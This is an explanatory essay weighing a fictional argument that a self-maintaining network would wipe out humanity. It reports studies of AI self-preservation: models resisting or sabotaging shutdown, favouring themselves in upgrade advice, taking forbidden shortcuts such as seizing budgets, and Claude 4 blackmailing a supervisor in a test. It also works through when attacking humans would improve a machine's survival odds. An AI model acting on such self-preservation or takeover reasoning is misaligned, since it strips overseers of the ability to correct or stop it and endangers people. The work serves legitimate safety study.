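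Whether connected machines would defend each other may depend on what each has learned to count as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to. In different versions, "I" meant the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), the running process, the whole family of related models, the model's goal, or its preferences. The statements contained no wishes or value judgments. Hao and Ho then asked each version to approve a proposal to end one of these things.

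Each version became more likely to refuse when the proposal would end whatever it identified with. Refusals rose by 45 percentage points when that was the weights, 52 when it was the running process and 27 when it was the family, but only 8 when it was the goal. The version that identified with the family became more willing to give up everything else. The versions that identified with their weights usually agreed to be shut down if an identical copy would carry on.

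These were choices in short written scenarios, and a model with real power might act differently. Still, they suggest that connecting machines isn't enough to make them one agent, and that designers have some influence over whether they become one. Collins wrote Computer One as a single system. He described the internet of 1997 in the same terms, although it was not a single system.

### A repair goal without limits

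Maintenance ordinarily serves a purpose. Engineers repair a railway so that trains can carry passengers, and killing the passengers would defeat that purpose. Computer One runs production, transport and energy for people, so if it exterminated them, the system it maintained would have no one to serve. The argument therefore holds only if maintaining the network outweighs everything else the network was built to do.

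The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more general form of this objection. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will therefore probably pursue it.
- They will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The fear of AI taking power depends on the last claim, which Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". He argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He accepts that AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned,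 but it wouldn't overthrow anyone.

Thorstad also criticises a mathematical defence of the argument, a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, it shows that under most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes, an agent does best by keeping its options open, which it can't do if it is shut down. Thorstad replies that we can learn little about which values training will produce by counting possible sets of values. He would become a robber if someone swapped the values he places on helping an old lady across the road and robbing her, but he was never close to having those values. He adds that, by the same reasoning, most agents would happily enter a large "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, and never leave.

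His evidence about real systems is weaker. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours for research. That shows the model can give the right answer, but not that it would act on it.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, give a reason for caution. They gave 23 models the same software-upgrade decision twice, casting each model first as the system in use and then as its proposed replacement. Most models reversed their advice in their own favour in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. They invented switching costs when they were the system in use and dismissed them when they were the replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its advice in its own favour only 3.5% of the time, though in a separate test it also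 agreed to make way for models with worse scores. The models may partly have been playing the roles they were given.

Thorstad's argument is a weaker objection to Collins's argument than to Omohundro's in one respect, because Collins's engineers build self-preservation into the network. But Collins still has to show that the network will pursue self-preservation whatever the consequences, and he never does.

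The best reply on his behalf is that machines often learn a simpler goal than their designers intended. Bales and his co-authors describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but was rewarded for points, so it steered in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Hours without a fault are much easier to measure than human welfare, so engineers who trained a network on its fault record could end up with one that pursued little besides avoiding faults.

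They could also use the repair instruction to protect people. A second paper, Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), lists the qualities that Nate Soares and colleagues wanted in a correctable machine in 2015, including a tendency to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons. If the network's list of parts includes the off switch, a broken switch counts as a fault. Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and a system that looks for faults should seek such evidence. This helps only if the network counts harm to people as a fault. If it counts only interruptions to its own running, it would treat the request as another threat.

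### Surviving without people

Collins's fourth step covers people only as possible causes of breakdown, but they also prevent breakdowns. Computer One makes its own parts and generates its own power, but that covers only the work somebody has thought to automate, and people also deal with failures that nobody planned for. A thorough scan for future malfunctions should therefore include the loss of human help.

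The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors offer a reply in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself would have to find a way to avoid being turned off. It may rationally make this more certain by ending its dependence on humans and then stopping them from disabling it. In the extreme case, it could eliminate people to guarantee that they posed no further threat. While it still needed human labour, it could pay people to work for it or covertly influence their leaders. On this view, depending on people delays the danger but also gives the machine a reason to end that dependence.

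Bengio and Thorstad disagree less than they seem to. Bengio's argument about conflict starts with a strong goal of self-preservation, and Thorstad doubts that such a goal would arise and be strong enough. Bengio expects it mainly because of instrumental convergence, which Thorstad disputes. But Bengio also suggests that people might install the goal deliberately, perhaps because they want a more human-like companion or would like AI to replace humanity. Thorstad's objections hardly apply to that possibility. The engineers in *Computer One* did something similar without foreseeing the result.

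### Whether attack would pay

Even a network that could live without people might prefer to live alongside them. Bengio and his co-authors accept that an AI and humanity could make a deal that benefits both, but they think it would probably last only until the AI was strong enough to win. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each can destroy the other, but that peace becomes unstable if one finds a way to win with near certainty. Bengio and his co-authors also compare AI to an invasive species, since companies design it to do what people do. This resembles Yakuda's niche argument, though a machine can do a person's job without needing the same food or space.

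Whether the network is better off attacking people or leaving them alone depends on the probabilities. Suppose, in an example invented for this reference, that the network's only goal is to survive for 100 years, and that people have a 1% chance each year of ending it. If it leaves them alone, its chance of surviving is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attack that succeeds half the time, and destroys the network when it fails, looks better because it gives the network a 50% chance.

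If the network has a 0.5% chance each year of breaking down for good without human upkeep, attacking gives it a 0.5 × 0.995^100 chance of surviving 100 years, about 0.30, and is no longer the better option. A public warning like Yakuda's could reverse this. If the warning raises the human threat to 2% a year, the network's chance of surviving without attacking falls to 0.98^100, about 0.13, and attacking is again the better option.

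In general, if an attack succeeds with probability a, people end the network with probability h each year, and it breaks down without them with probability b each year, attack improves its chance of surviving T years when

a(1 − b)^T > (1 − h)^T

If b is at least as large as h, an attack with any chance of failing never improves the network's chance of survival, however far ahead the network plans. With h at 1%, b at 0.5% and a at one half, attacking improves that chance only if the network plans more than about 138 years ahead. Over 10 years with h at 1%, the network has a 0.90 chance of surviving in peace, while an attack with even odds of success gives it at most 0.50. A machine that planned only as far as its next service would leave people alone, so Collins needs the repair goal to be open-ended in time as well as in scope.

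The network could also make itself harder to switch off. If keeping spare copies of itself cut the human threat from 1% a year to 0.1%, it would have about a 90% chance of surviving the century in peace, much better than its chances if it attacked. Collins strengthened this objection without noticing when he told his critics that nobody could simply switch the network off. His argument requires people to be dangerous enough to be worth killing, yet weak enough to lose a war. If they can't switch the network off, they aren't much of a threat, and it has little reason to risk attacking them.

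The calculation treats the yearly risks as constant, assumes the network knows them, and ignores every goal except survival. It also assumes the network must choose once, when it could wait. If the network expected its chance of winning to rise from 50% to 90% over the next ten years, waiting would give it about 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81, before any breakdowns. Bengio and his co-authors expect a weaker AI to hide its aims for similar reasons, but add that an AI facing replacement might attack early, even with poor odds.

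Collins also leaves out limited attacks, such as disabling a few laboratories or cutting the power for a day to frighten people. He gives no reason why the network should go straight to extermination, and on these numbers it should do so only if people remained a serious threat after it had tried everything milder.

### Experiments on shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested how language models respond when they are about to be shut down. It gave them a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

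In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team then repeated the test in a slightly different form. Over 1,000 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight ahead with the shutdown only 7% of the time, on a strict measure that counted even a pause to look around as a failure. When the team warned the model in advance and told it to comply, the figure rose to 84%. It reached 100% when they made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, and stayed there when they told the model that a newer one would replace it. The team concluded that the model had been confused about which instruction mattered more, and that the test was poor evidence of a drive to survive.

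A reader objected in the comments that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. Clear instructions might outweigh that reasoning without removing it. One reply distinguished resisting a shutdown that would interrupt the current task from a general tendency to stay on, and said the experiment showed only the first. That seems the fairer reading, but the first alone could make a machine dangerous if its task were very long, and Computer One's task of maintaining itself never ends.

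*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 63,000 trials on seven models. Each trial inserted a stop request into a record of software work and gave the model a way to check that the request was genuine. Across all seven models, the rates of failure to comply were 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% on the three sets of tasks. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on. When they gave a reason, they often said that they doubted the request or wanted to finish the work, but the reasons they gave may not be what caused the behaviour.

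Without the means to check, Qwen's failure rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5%. Some models had the opposite problem, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests that the researchers had hidden in files. This matters for the switch that Collins wanted on the internet, because any saboteur could shut down a network that obeyed every stop command. The network's repair system would have good reason to question some of those commands.

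These results bear mainly on Collins's second assumption, that repair would outweigh everything else. Current models sometimes put unfinished work ahead of an order to stop, but usually they don't, and clear instructions make a large difference. That counts against his claim that Asimov's first law would be useless because no instruction to a learning system can be absolute, since an instruction obeyed in all 1,000 of 1,000 runs is very useful even if it isn't absolute.

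There is less evidence on attack. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models office-style computing tasks with a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or interfering with shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs. Blocking the proper route raised the number from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210, while telling the models that success was critical made no difference. If Computer One behaved the same way, it would try the milder options first and turn to war when they failed, though stealing a budget is far less serious than killing people.

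Pre-emption remains almost untested. Biyani and colleagues say that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would pass their test perfectly. The nearest case is a 2025 Anthropic experiment that Thorstad describes in his paper on shutdown. Claude 4 read fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. It acted against him before the shutdown, but he had already decided to shut it down, whereas Computer One kills people who have made no such plan. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that the experiment made harmful action the only way for the model to protect its goal.

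The experiments on models protecting each other and on what "I" refers to for a model are relevant to whether many machines would act as one. None of the experiments shows whether a machine could survive without people, because people supplied the hardware and electricity for every model tested.
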